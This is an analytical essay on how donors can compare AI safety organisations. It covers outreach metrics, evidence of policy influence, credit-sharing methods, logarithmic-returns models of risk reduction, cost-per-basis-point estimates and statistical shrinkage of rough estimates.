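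Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argues that minutes are the wrong unit if the goal is to get people to act. His main example is a Siliconversations video that urged viewers to email their political representatives using a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5 per cent. A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been a rate of only 0.14 per cent.

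Trazzi attributes the difference to the request itself. The whole Siliconversations video was about sending an email, while other videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link in the description. He suggests replacing minutes with successful actions:

quality-adjusted views = views × audience × fidelity × alignment of message × actions per view

Abramovitch had already answered a similar objection in the comments on his own study. He agreed that funders really want career changes, protests or letters to the government, but he regarded minutes as a reasonable proxy for the engagement that leads to them. He argued that people seldom act on a one-minute clip, and that those who make a big career change often do so after engaging with a set of ideas for one to three years. Trazzi partly agrees, and calls his own formula a bit short-sighted because a video may be only the first step towards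 a career change years later.

The better unit depends on the theory of change. ControlAI can count emails within days, so a donor who wants to pressure legislators should ask for emails per dollar. Emails per dollar would be a poor test of a technical podcast meant to attract researchers. Counting emails also rewards creators for asking viewers to do something easy, and 2,000 emails may have little influence if legislators recognise them as part of a campaign.

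One of the best-documented video projects still has no such measure. AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, expected its first long video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. According to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), it got 8.9 million and cost $0.11 per hour watched, including staff time, while the second video cost $0.39 per hour. That is about 545 and 154 viewer-minutes per dollar, so a donor who had judged the channel by its first video would have expected three and a half times as much viewing time per dollar as the second delivered. 80,000 Hours promoted the first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, which a new channel could not do.

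Messinger thinks an hour of watching could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. That would mean the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. She reports that even the $33 figure compares well with other programmes 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. But the team has no good data on whether viewers change their behaviour, and Messinger calls the lack of a measure of final outcomes its biggest open question.

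Surveys can provide some evidence of whether communication work changes people's minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, which mainly informs the public through newspapers and magazines, asks people whether an article or video changed their mind about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Its founder reports that an average of 22 per cent changed their minds and did not change them back. He estimates 1.8 million such conversions, and 254 minutes of attention per dollar. These estimates rely mostly on circulation figures, which he thinks may be too high. People answering a survey may also read more carefully than people skimming the news. Even so, a donor learns more from a measured change of opinion than from minutes of attention alone. A donor could ask a video channel to run the same kind of survey, with a comparison group that had not seen the video.

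### Signs that a policy group has influence

Policy groups produce much less that donors can count. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In explaining the grant, it cites the think tank's several years of work with senior officials and the coverage it had placed in *The Times*, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and on BBC Radio. This is good evidence of access and competence, but the grant is meant to help defend Britain's existing position on AI safety, so success would mean that the government keeps a policy it already has. An outsider could easily conclude that the policy was never under serious threat, even if the think tank's work had saved it.

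Meetings are the easiest sign of influence to count. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, and a group can tell donors whom it has briefed. But officials often meet people they don't intend to agree with, and a group can raise its count by meeting junior staff who make no decisions. A second meeting requested by the official is better evidence of influence than five requested by the group.

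If a group publishes its proposals, a donor can compare them with the final law. Similar wording is strong evidence of the group's influence when the clause is unusual and the group proposed it first. It is weaker evidence when ten organisations asked for the same thing, or when the group recommended what it had heard the government was already planning. A donor can ask for dated drafts and for the names of other groups that worked on the clause.

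Citations by officials are public, and an evaluator can define in advance which ones will count. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* do this for the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027". Success requires two separate official citations of material that the project first released after 1 August 2026. References to "AI 2027" do not count because it came out earlier. This cut-off stops the project from crediting new funding with the success of its old work. However, the test misses any influence that takes longer than the forecast allows, and it may count citations that officials use merely to support decisions they have already made.

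Some groups place people in government jobs. A donor can check how many are still there and what they work on, but should subtract those who would have got a similar job anyway, as with graduates of training programmes. Officials also have to carry out the government's policy, even if the organisation that placed them disagrees with it.

A change in the law is closest to the intended effect, but it takes years and may achieve little. Legislators may weaken the bill before it passes, the regulator may lack the money to enforce it, or a later government may repeal it. Donors who count laws should ask what AI companies now have to do that they were not doing before.

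### Who gets the credit for a law

When a law passes, many people can claim some credit. A think tank may have drafted a clause, a video may have prompted emails that persuaded a legislator to support it, and another group may have talked a company out of opposing it. To judge one group's role, a donor can use process tracing, a method from political science. The donor writes down each step by which the group supposedly changed the law, lists rival explanations, and looks for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

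Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a clause in a law exists only because of a policy group. The donor then sees an email in which the official who drafted the law asks the group for wording. If such an email is eight times as likely when the group was decisive as when it was not, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 per cent. A press release in which the group celebrates the clause should barely change the estimate, because the group would probably have issued it either way.

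A group may have helped by raising a bill's odds of passing, even if it was not decisive. If the bill had a 40 per cent chance of passing without the group and 50 per cent with it, the group added 10 percentage points. Its work was equally good whether the bill passed or failed, but its annual report will probably mention the bill only if it passed.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit so that the shares always add up to the whole. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. For example, a bill might need one senator to sponsor it and at least one of two advocacy groups to build support. The three could join in six different orders. The senator's arrival makes the bill succeed in four of them and each group's does so in one, so the senator gets two-thirds of the credit and each group gets a sixth.

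The bill would fail without the senator, so the senator's counterfactual impact is one whole law. It would still pass if either group alone were missing, so each group's counterfactual impact is zero. If one group already has enough money, funding the other achieves nothing, whatever its Shapley share. Donors should therefore use counterfactual impact to decide where to give next. Shapley shares are more useful for checking past claims, because three organisations cannot each be responsible for half of the same law.

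Even when it is clear who deserves credit for a law, important laws are so rare that a policy group's record can mislead donors as badly as a research group's. A group with a 10 per cent chance of securing an important law each year will more likely than not have secured none after five years. Over that period, a donor learns more from earlier signs of progress, such as a legislator adopting the group's draft, provided the group named those signs in advance.

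Many groups also have good reasons to keep their influence private. Politicians like to take credit for their own bills, and officials may stop consulting an adviser who boasts about being consulted. As with MIRI's unpublished research, outsiders can't tell whether a group is being discreet or has no results. Donors can ask two or three officials in confidence what they would have done without the group's help, preferably including one official the group did not choose.

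### Converting one kind of result into another

These methods can help a donor choose between two similar video channels, or between two groups trying to influence the same bill, but they do not produce a common unit for comparing different kinds of work. One way to make that comparison is to calculate how much one kind of work would have to achieve to match another.

MATS spends an estimated $102,000 for each additional researcher if 40 per cent of its fellows would have entered the field anyway. To match that, the $1 million that Abramovitch assumed for Miles's videos would have to produce about ten additional researchers. Ten seems quite plausible, because Abramovitch asked only about 50 people and came across three who credited Miles with their careers. Some of these researchers might have found AI safety without the videos, though, and several could also be counted in a training programme's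 results. The comparison also does not measure what a new channel would achieve, since its viewers may already have seen Miles.

Suppose that giving a policy group $1 million raises the chance of a particular law passing by 2 percentage points. The same money would pay for about ten additional researchers through MATS, so the two donations are equally cost-effective if the law is worth 500 researchers. A donor who expects governments to enforce the law against AI companies might value it much more highly, while one who thinks safety depends on a technical breakthrough might prefer the ten researchers even if the $1 million guaranteed that the law would pass. To settle their disagreement, both would have to estimate how much the law and the researchers would each reduce the probability of catastrophe.

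## Can the reduction in risk itself be estimated?

To compare a law with ten researchers, a donor needs a unit that applies to both. The obvious candidate is the change in the probability of catastrophe, which is usually estimated in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A fall from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent is one basis point. Most of the estimates below concern human extinction, or something about as bad, over roughly the next century.

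Suppose the law would lower the probability of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent, or by 50 basis points. The $1 million donation that raises its chance of passing by 2 percentage points would then lower the risk by 2 per cent of 50 basis points, which is one basis point. The ten researchers that MATS could add for the same money would match this if each lowered the risk by a tenth of a basis point. But nobody knows whether such a law would lower the risk by 50 basis points, by 5 or not at all.

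### A model with logarithmic returns

One shortcut is to start with the whole field instead of a single organisation, and assume that every doubling of total effort lowers the risk by the same fraction. Going from $5 billion to $10 billion then does about as much good as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, although the second step costs twice as much. The model needs four inputs:

- p is the probability of catastrophe.
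- r is the relative fall in that probability for each doubling of effort.
- x is the total effort in dollars.
- Δx is the donation.

A donation raises total effort from x to x + Δx, which is log₂(1 + Δx/x) doublings. When the donation is small compared with x, this is almost exactly Δx ÷ (x ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.693. A full doubling lowers the risk by p × r, so:

fall in risk ≈ p × r × Δx ÷ (x ln 2)

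(The exact formula has −ln(1 − r) in place of r. This raises the result by about 3 per cent when r is 5 per cent, and by 12 per cent when r is 20 per cent.)

As an example with invented inputs, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent and falls by 5 per cent with each doubling of total effort, which currently stands at $5 billion, and a donor gives $1 million.

0.10 × 0.05 × $1 million ÷ ($5 billion × 0.693) ≈ 0.0000014

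The donation lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1.4 in a million, or 0.014 basis points. At that rate, lowering it by one basis point costs about $69 million.

The table keeps total effort and the donation the same and varies the other two inputs. Each cell shows the fall in risk from a $1 million donation, in millionths, followed by the cost of reducing risk by one basis point.

| | r = 0.5% | r = 5% | r = 20% |
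|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2% | 0.03 ($3.5 billion) | 0.3 ($350 million) | 1.2 ($87 million) |
| p = 10% | 0.14 ($690 million) | 1.4 ($69 million) | 5.8 ($17 million) |
| p = 50% | 0.7 ($140 million) | 7 ($14 million) | 29 ($3.5 million) |

The results span a factor of 1,000, because p varies by a factor of 25 and r by a factor of 40. Even this range may be too narrow. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, well below the lowest value in the table. Experts in the subject put it at 3 per cent.

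Total effort is also harder to estimate than it looks. If the work has to be finished before AI becomes dangerous, x should include everything people will spend by then. A donor who expects the $5 billion to grow to $50 billion by that point should divide every fall in risk in the table by ten and multiply every cost by ten, unless early spending achieves something that later spending can't.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

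Owen Cotton-Barratt derived this pattern for research in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, part of a series he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was interested in one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take. His derivation goes as follows:

1. Each problem has a difficulty D. People solve it once they have spent D on it, and get nothing before that.
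2. They are so unsure of D that they would not put more than about 30 per cent on any range from X to 10X.
3. As an approximation, they can treat every doubling between a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest plausible difficulty b as equally likely to contain D.
4. The chance of solving the problem by the time they have spent z is then ln(z/a) ÷ ln(b/a), which rises by the same amount every time z doubles.
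5. If they have spent z without success, D must be higher than z. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is 1 ÷ [z × ln(b/z)].

This helps to interpret r. Let s be the probability that the problem has a solution below b. If solving alignment would remove all the risk, then r = s × ln 2 ÷ ln(b/z). An r of 5 per cent corresponds to about a one in three chance that a hundredfold increase in total effort would solve alignment. Someone who thinks the chance is one in two should use 7.5 per cent. r should be lower if AI companies might ignore the solution.

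The logarithm limits the effect of some large disagreements. If it takes a 10,000-fold increase to have the same one in three chance, r only falls from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt concludes that for problems that might be easy and might be extremely hard, this part of the calculation rarely changes the answer by more than about a factor of ten. However, the logarithm does not limit the effect of mistakes about s. If alignment is impossible, s is zero and so is the value of the research.

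*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* lists other exceptions. For example, the cost of clearing a huge pile of rubbish is roughly proportional to the amount removed, so the returns aren't logarithmic.

Whole fields may also have logarithmic returns, because researchers solve the easy problems first. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites drug development in the United States, where total approvals have grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. He also shows how to estimate returns from past progress. If funding for medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and people gain six months of healthy life every decade, each doubling of total funding adds about 14 months. Alignment has no measure of progress comparable to healthy life expectancy, so r remains a guess.

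This argument for logarithmic returns may not apply to alignment yet, because returns can be better than logarithmic early in a field's life and alignment is young. Cotton-Barratt's version for whole fields assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best, so people who think a few projects account for most of the value of alignment research can't rely on it. They can still use the version for a single problem.

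### What cancels when two organisations are compared

For someone choosing between alignment organisations, the thousandfold uncertainty matters much less than it seems. Let m be the value of an organisation's next dollar relative to the average next dollar in the field. The effect of a donation to organisation A is then p × r × m(A) × Δx ÷ (x ln 2). Dividing this by the effect of an equal donation to organisation B leaves:

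effect of A ÷ effect of B = m(A) ÷ m(B)

If A's next dollar does three times as much as B's, A is three times as cost-effective in every cell of the table. At the pessimistic end, $1 million lowers the risk by 0.09 in a million if given to A and 0.03 in a million if given to B. At the optimistic end, the figures are 87 and 29 in a million. Donors who disagree completely about the probability of catastrophe should still choose the same organisation if they agree about what each organisation would do with the money. They can focus on evidence about that, such as whether someone else would have done the same research or whether a programme's extra trainees would have entered the field anyway.

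The effort term cancels only if both organisations add to the same pool of effort. Suppose people have spent $4 billion on technical research and $1 billion on policy, and doubling either would lower the risk by the same fraction. The average extra dollar spent on policy would then lower the risk four times as much as one spent on research. A donor choosing between a research group and a policy group therefore needs r and x for each kind of work, but still doesn't need p.

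Even p stops cancelling when the organisations matter in different worlds. Imagine that alignment turns out to be either hard, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, or easy, with a 2 per cent risk. Organisation A lowers the risk by the same fraction in both cases. Organisation B prepares emergency measures that are useful only if alignment is hard, but then lower the risk by twice as large a fraction. Which one is better depends on how likely the hard case is:

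| Chance that alignment is hard | Overall risk | Share of the risk that lies in the hard case | B's effect relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 3.9% | 51% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 2.8% | 29% | 0.6 |

Here the donor has to take a view on the level of risk, because it decides the ranking.

Michael Dickens faced the same problem when he compared technical research with policy work in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). He was pessimistic about solving alignment in time. His median guesses were that solving it would cost $100 billion and that people would spend only $1 billion. He compared a donation to a vote, which changes the result only if the election is otherwise tied. Similarly, an extra dollar for research is decisive only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of the cost of solving alignment.

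The two guesses differed a hundredfold, but Dickens was so unsure of both that their plausible ranges overlapped a great deal. In his model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, the ratio rose above 1,000, but research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50%.

The result is so unstable because it depends on the donor's uncertainty as well as their best guess. Suppose the cost of a solution is most likely 100 times what people will spend, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A donor who puts about two-thirds of the probability between 10 and 1,000 times should value an extra dollar of research about 200 times as highly as a donor who puts it between 32 and 316 times. Cotton-Barratt's model avoids this sensitivity by treating every doubling of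 the cost as equally likely, which is reasonable for someone who has no idea how hard alignment is. Dickens had a definite view that solving it would cost much more than the field could afford, so that assumption would have misrepresented his beliefs.

### Sempere's evaluations of 12 organisations

Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) tested whether anyone could numerically evaluate longtermist organisations, which aim to improve the distant future, often by preventing extinction. It covered 12 of them, including 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute, and mostly left out those that Larks reviewed every year. For each one, Sempere listed questions an evaluator would have to answer to reach a number, then gave tentative answers.

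He had expected to end up with something like GiveWell's estimates, only many orders of magnitude more uncertain. Such estimates could still have been useful. If one organisation produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good for a given amount of money and another produces between 0.01 and 1,000, he would choose the first even though the ranges overlap. But he never produced a ranking, which would have required him to put numbers on the remaining uncertainties about each organisation and convert a parliamentary group's influence, a think tank's reports and a website's discussions into a common unit. One candidate was the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future, but estimating how many of these a think tank produces is much harder than choosing the unit.

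For LessWrong, Sempere counted 100 votes on posts as roughly equal to two weeks of a researcher's work. The 40,000 votes cast in 2020 then came to about 17 years of research, from a site with around six full-time staff. That looks like a good return, but he had invented the conversion rate, and he noted that people might have written many of the posts elsewhere anyway. He could not trace how the work of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, affected policy, and relied partly on the fact that Open Philanthropy was still funding it.

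The most informative case was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. ALLFED used a published model which gave about a 95 per cent probability that an extra dollar for its kind of work was more cost-effective than one for AI safety. Sempere kept the model but replaced some inputs, including the chance of cost overruns and the benefit of ALLFED's work if people put it into practice, and the probability fell to about 50 per cent. He did not trust the original 95 per cent, but he thought the result suggested that the case for working on food after disasters was fairly robust, since it held up under much more pessimistic inputs.

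Sempere warned readers not to base real decisions on the evaluations as they stood. He counted two significant mistakes in his earlier evaluation of 24 grants, and significant errors about at least three of the ten posts in another.

### What a basis point should cost

Sempere later tried to set prices for risk reduction itself. SoGive, which evaluates charities, commissioned the work, and he published it some years afterwards as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026). Existential risks are those that threaten extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He calculated a price low enough that funders should accept it eagerly, a price so high that they should always refuse, and an estimate for technical AI safety research:

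| Estimate | Inputs | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Accept eagerly | Funders have $3 billion to $15 billion and spend it all to remove a total risk of 7 to 30% | About $5.4 million |
| Technical AI safety research | 300 to 10,000 people, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year for 3 to 7 years, have lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points | Median $27 million |
| Always refuse | 10 million to 100 million people, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years, remove a risk of 100% | About $3 billion |

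The two limits are about 550 times apart, yet the earlier table of invented inputs extends beyond both, from $3.5 million per basis point in its best case to $3.5 billion in its worst. The same $1 million donation could be an excellent opportunity or a waste of money, depending only on p and r.

The estimate for technical research depends heavily on which average is used. The median cost is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion. In a few of the simulated cases the research hardly lowers the risk, so the cost per basis point is enormous, and these cases dominate the mean. Averaging basis points per million dollars instead gives 0.136, or about $7 million per basis point, which is more useful for donors who want to know how much risk reduction to expect from their money. A single figure in dollars per basis point is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which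 kind of average it is.

The estimate also has problems that better statistics can't fix. It divides everything the field has achieved by everything it has cost, so it gives an average, which is weak evidence of what the next dollar would achieve. Sempere deliberately modelled only the positive part of the field's impact, although he thought the overall impact might be negative because talk of powerful AI can attract people who want to build it. SoGive suspected that all four inputs were inaccurate. It thought the field might be smaller than Sempere assumed, careers so far much shorter and the risk reduction larger, all of which would make research look cheaper, but that each person might cost more, which would have the opposite effect.

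*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* also collects earlier figures, which run from $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point. Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. One figure, $3.5 billion, is based on the value of saving people alive today. Lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves 700,000 of 7 billion people on average, and saving that many through global health charities at $5,000 each would cost $3.5 billion. That is the most a donor should pay for a basis point before giving to global health instead. A donor choosing between alignment organisations can't learn from it what a basis point costs. Sempere illustrates the difference between value and price with headphones, which he might value at $6,000 but can buy for less than $500.

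The same list includes an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a research group whose model compares different causes. Under the model's default settings, spending $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6 per cent. Sempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, which gives $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 80 times as much.

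### A calculator for careers

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a calculator to help decide between working on AI safety and starting a company to earn money for charity. It expresses the value of a safety career as an equivalent donation to GiveWell's charities. The main default inputs are:

- a 0.75 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5 per cent relative fall in that risk for each doubling of research effort
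- 1.7 years of research by the student, adjusted for a beginner's lower output, compared with about 15,000 years by the whole field
- a 30 per cent allowance for work that nobody else would have done
- about 90 billion people at stake, mostly in future generations
- $4,000 to save a life through GiveWell, raised to about $5,400 because advanced AI might make some of that good redundant or cut the saved lives short

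In the logarithmic formula, with years of research in place of dollars, these inputs give a risk reduction of about 1.8 in 100 million. Multiplying that by 90 billion people gives roughly 1,700 lives, which would cost GiveWell's charities about $9 million to save. The calculator itself gives a higher total of $13.6 million. The student concluded that they would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year between graduating and the arrival of human-level AI to do as much good.

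The student said the fall in risk per doubling was the input they were least confident about. They took it from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that suggested 5 to 10 per cent, and knew of no measurement of it. The number of people at stake affects the result even more. If the calculator counted only the 8 billion people alive today, the result would be about 11 times lower.

When a donor compares two alignment organisations, most of these inputs cancel. The comparison then depends on how much good work each would add and what share of that work would have happened anyway. The calculator puts that share at 30 per cent, a figure based on judgement.

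One commenter thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. The student suggested assuming a 90 per cent chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 10 per cent, which gives an average reduction of 8 per cent. The commenter was not convinced by this approach, and thought it more important for someone entering the field to understand how past safety work had done harm and how to avoid repeating it. The same is true for donors, because a small chance of harm barely changes the average for the field but can reverse the ranking of two organisations if one of them is much more likely to speed up AI development.

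Rethink Priorities' model allows for harm. Its default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4 per cent chance of having no effect on the risk, and a 70 per cent chance that any effect is good. The project therefore has about a 2.5 per cent chance of reducing the risk and a 1.1 per cent chance of increasing it. If the two effects were equally large, the possible harm would cancel more than 40 per cent of the expected benefit.

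### Made-up inputs and real disagreements

The best argument for building these models is that people can use them to see what they disagree about. Sempere disagreed strongly with ALLFED's inputs but appreciated having a model to disagree with. Once he had changed the numbers, anyone could see which changes moved the answer from 95 to 50 per cent and look for evidence on those inputs. If ALLFED had only said that its work was highly cost-effective, he could only have replied that he doubted it. Similarly, readers who are more optimistic about alignment can use Dickens's model to see how optimistic they would have to be for research to beat policy.

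The main argument against these estimates is that invented inputs produce precise-looking outputs. A figure of $5.4 million per basis point looks measured, but it comes from dividing a guess about funders' money by a guess about total risk. Readers are likely to remember the figure and forget the range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. They also have little chance of noticing mistakes, because hardly anyone has a sense of what a basis point ought to cost. The conversion of Rethink Priorities' figures is off by a factor of 80. Most donors would notice an error of that size in the price of a malaria net, which would be $480 instead of $6.

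People can also choose their inputs to fit a conclusion. Dickens said he had already decided to give to policy work when he built his model, and would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that decision. He would have changed his mind if he could find no reasonable way to make the model fit. His model therefore shows that his choice is consistent with numbers he finds plausible, but it is not independent evidence that policy work is better.

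These objections rule out using the absolute figures to rank organisations, since nobody can defend one value of r over another ten times as large. They are much weaker against comparisons in which the shared inputs cancel. An answer to the forum question *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects* similarly argues that numbers help grantmakers clarify their intuitions and compare options within their own models, but that a public evaluator probably could not do much with them because the uncertainty is so large.

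A donor can get most of the benefit in an hour or two. For each input that differs between the two organisations, they can write down a low and a high value for each organisation, mark which values are guesses, and check whether any value reverses the ranking. If one does, that input is the one to investigate. If none does, the ranking is as reliable as the ranges, but the donor should still shrink the estimated gap between the organisations, and shrink it more when the guesses are rougher.

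Absolute figures can still help a donor spot estimates that are probably too optimistic. The imaginary law at the start of this section cost $1 million per basis point of risk reduction, less than a fifth of the price Sempere thought funders should accept eagerly. Opportunities that good may exist, but more likely the law would lower the risk by less than 50 basis points, or $1 million would raise its chance of passing by less than 2 percentage points. The donor should check both estimates before giving.

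## How should a rough estimate be weighed against convincing evidence without numbers?

The imaginary law seemed too good to be true because it would have lowered the risk far more cheaply than funders normally expect. A donor who doubts the estimate for that reason is combining it with a prior, which is their view of what such opportunities are usually worth. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves a noisy estimate towards the typical value for similar opportunities, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. Donors can include evidence without numbers in the same calculation, so they don't have to choose between that evidence and a rough estimate.

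In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for shrinkage. He criticised donors who multiplied several guesses together and gave to the charity with the highest result. For example, someone might be able to save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown. Karnofsky also thought that such donors would reward secrecy, because a charity could announce that it was working on the programme with the highest estimate and withhold its own results in case they lowered the figure.

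His simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same rule would give the first restaurant about 3.97 stars and the second about 4.70.

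### How the adjustment works

Charities don't have a number of reviews to plug into such a rule. Karnofsky therefore asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out the equivalent for cost-effectiveness estimates. Amodei assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve. Since organisations can differ by large factors, it is convenient to use logarithms, so that 1× becomes 0, 10× becomes 1 and 100× becomes 2. The adjustment needs four inputs:

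- m is the typical organisation's cost-effectiveness.
- s is the spread of organisations around m, as a standard deviation.
- x is the estimate for the organisation in question.
- e is the standard deviation of the error in that estimate.

The weight on the estimate is w = s² ÷ (s² + e²), and the rest of the weight goes to the prior:

shrunken estimate = w × x + (1 − w) × m

Suppose a typical alignment organisation counts as 1×, so m is 0, and s is 0.5. About two-thirds of organisations are then within a factor of three or so of the typical one. A donor is considering two of them:

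1. **A bold guess.** The estimate is 100×, with an error of 1.0, or a factor of ten in either direction. The weight is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, so the logarithm falls from 2 to 0.4, which is about 2.5×.
2. **A firmer estimate.** The estimate is 10×, with an error of 0.25, or a factor of 1.8. The weight is 0.25 ÷ 0.3125 = 0.8, so the logarithm falls from 1 to 0.8, which is about 6.3×.

The bold guess of 100× started ten times as high as the other estimate, but after adjusting for the prior it is less than half as high. Luck is a much likelier explanation for such a high estimate than real quality, because under this prior only about one organisation in 30,000 is really that good, while about one estimate in 44 has an error large enough to make an ordinary organisation look that good.

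These results are medians. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should compare means, which are higher because an organisation can exceed the median by much more than it can fall short of it. The means are about 4.3× for the bold guess and 7.2× for the firmer estimate, so the firmer estimate still ranks higher. The organisation with the bold guess still has about a one in five chance of being better, so further investigation may be worthwhile before a large gift.

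Many people try to be cautious by cutting a high estimate by some round figure. Karnofsky objects that the size of such cuts doesn't depend on how rough the estimate is. Even a 90 per cent cut to the bold guess leaves 10×, which is still higher than the firmer estimate after the donor has shrunk it to 7.2×.

Shrinkage also raises unusually low estimates. A rough estimate of 0.1×, with an error of 1.0, becomes about 0.6×. A single rough calculation that makes an organisation look bad isn't enough reason to dismiss it. The first calculation for Trazzi's TikTok videos made them look bad before he corrected the data.

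### When the bold guess wins

The ranking depends on how much organisations really differ. The table shows the results of the same calculation with wider priors. Each result is a median, with the mean in brackets.

| Spread of the prior (s) | About two-thirds of organisations are within a factor of | Bold guess of 100× | Firmer estimate of 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.5× (4.3×) | 6.3× (7.2×) |
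| 0.75 | 5.6 | 5.2× (13.6×) | 7.9× (9.2×) |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10× (38×) | 8.7× (10×) |

In the middle row, the organisation with the bold guess is probably the worse choice, but its chance of being extraordinarily good is large enough to give it the higher mean. This holds whenever the spread is above about 0.65, so the donor has to judge whether more than a third of alignment organisations are at least 4.5 times better or worse than the typical one. Someone who believes that a few projects account for most of the value will probably think so.

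The most serious weakness of shrinkage for alignment is that nobody can look up the right prior. BeerAdvocate at least knew the average score of its beers, but it gave no formal reason for adding ten imaginary reviews rather than one or 100. Karnofsky believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it chose a smaller number. For charities, he could not say whether the prior should come from similar charities, all charities or all attempts to do good.

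David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay, showed how much the choice of prior matters even in global health. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a programme in the best 5 per cent. If most charities' costs per life saved fall within a tenfold range, the typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they fall within a 10,000-fold range, the typical cost is about $4,500, or 17 times as much.

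The bell curve is also a guess. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed with Karnofsky that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but pointed out that some health programmes do harm. A logarithmic scale cannot represent harm because it contains only positive numbers, so a donor to alignment should allow for it separately. For example, if the organisation with the firmer estimate has a 20 per cent chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its mean falls from 7.2× to 4.3×, which removes its whole lead.

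Karnofsky had met many people who argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because the stakes were so high that any chance of success was enough. He replied with a version of the formula on an ordinary scale. If a claim of size X has an error as large as X itself, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 100 becomes about 0.01. This result depends on the bell curve, which Ord also thought was wrong for claims about enormous stakes. A prior that allowed for more extreme values would discount huge claims less. Donors choosing between alignment organisations can largely avoid the dispute, because the value of preventing extinction is the same whichever organisation they choose.

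Amodei did not expect donors to use his formula for precise calculations. He saw it mainly as a way to show that raw estimates are misleading, and thought nobody could reliably put numbers on everything that belongs in a prior. That seems right for alignment, but trying both a narrow prior and a wide one is still useful, because a ranking that stays the same under both does not depend on which one is chosen.

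### Choosing from the top of a list

Donors usually compare many organisations and become interested in whichever has the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this top estimate will be too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, and those that are too high are more likely to rank first.

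Suppose three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average around 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). If a donor makes rough guesses about 30 identical organisations, each with an error of 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, the highest guess will therefore typically be about 100 times too high. The bold guess of 100× could easily result from picking the highest guess in this way. With errors of 0.25, the highest would typically be only about three times too high, so luck alone is a poor explanation for a firm estimate of 10×.

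The problem shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If three options are one standard error apart, the person choosing will pick the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimate the chosen option by 0.54 standard errors on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected because of an error in their simulation. If three organisations are a factor of ten apart and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the person choosing will overestimate the chosen organisation by a factor of about three and a half.

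Even so, the donor may not need to choose differently. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is that people expect too much from their choice, which may still be the best available. If every estimate is equally rough and the prior is the same for all, shrinkage lowers the high estimates without changing the ranking.

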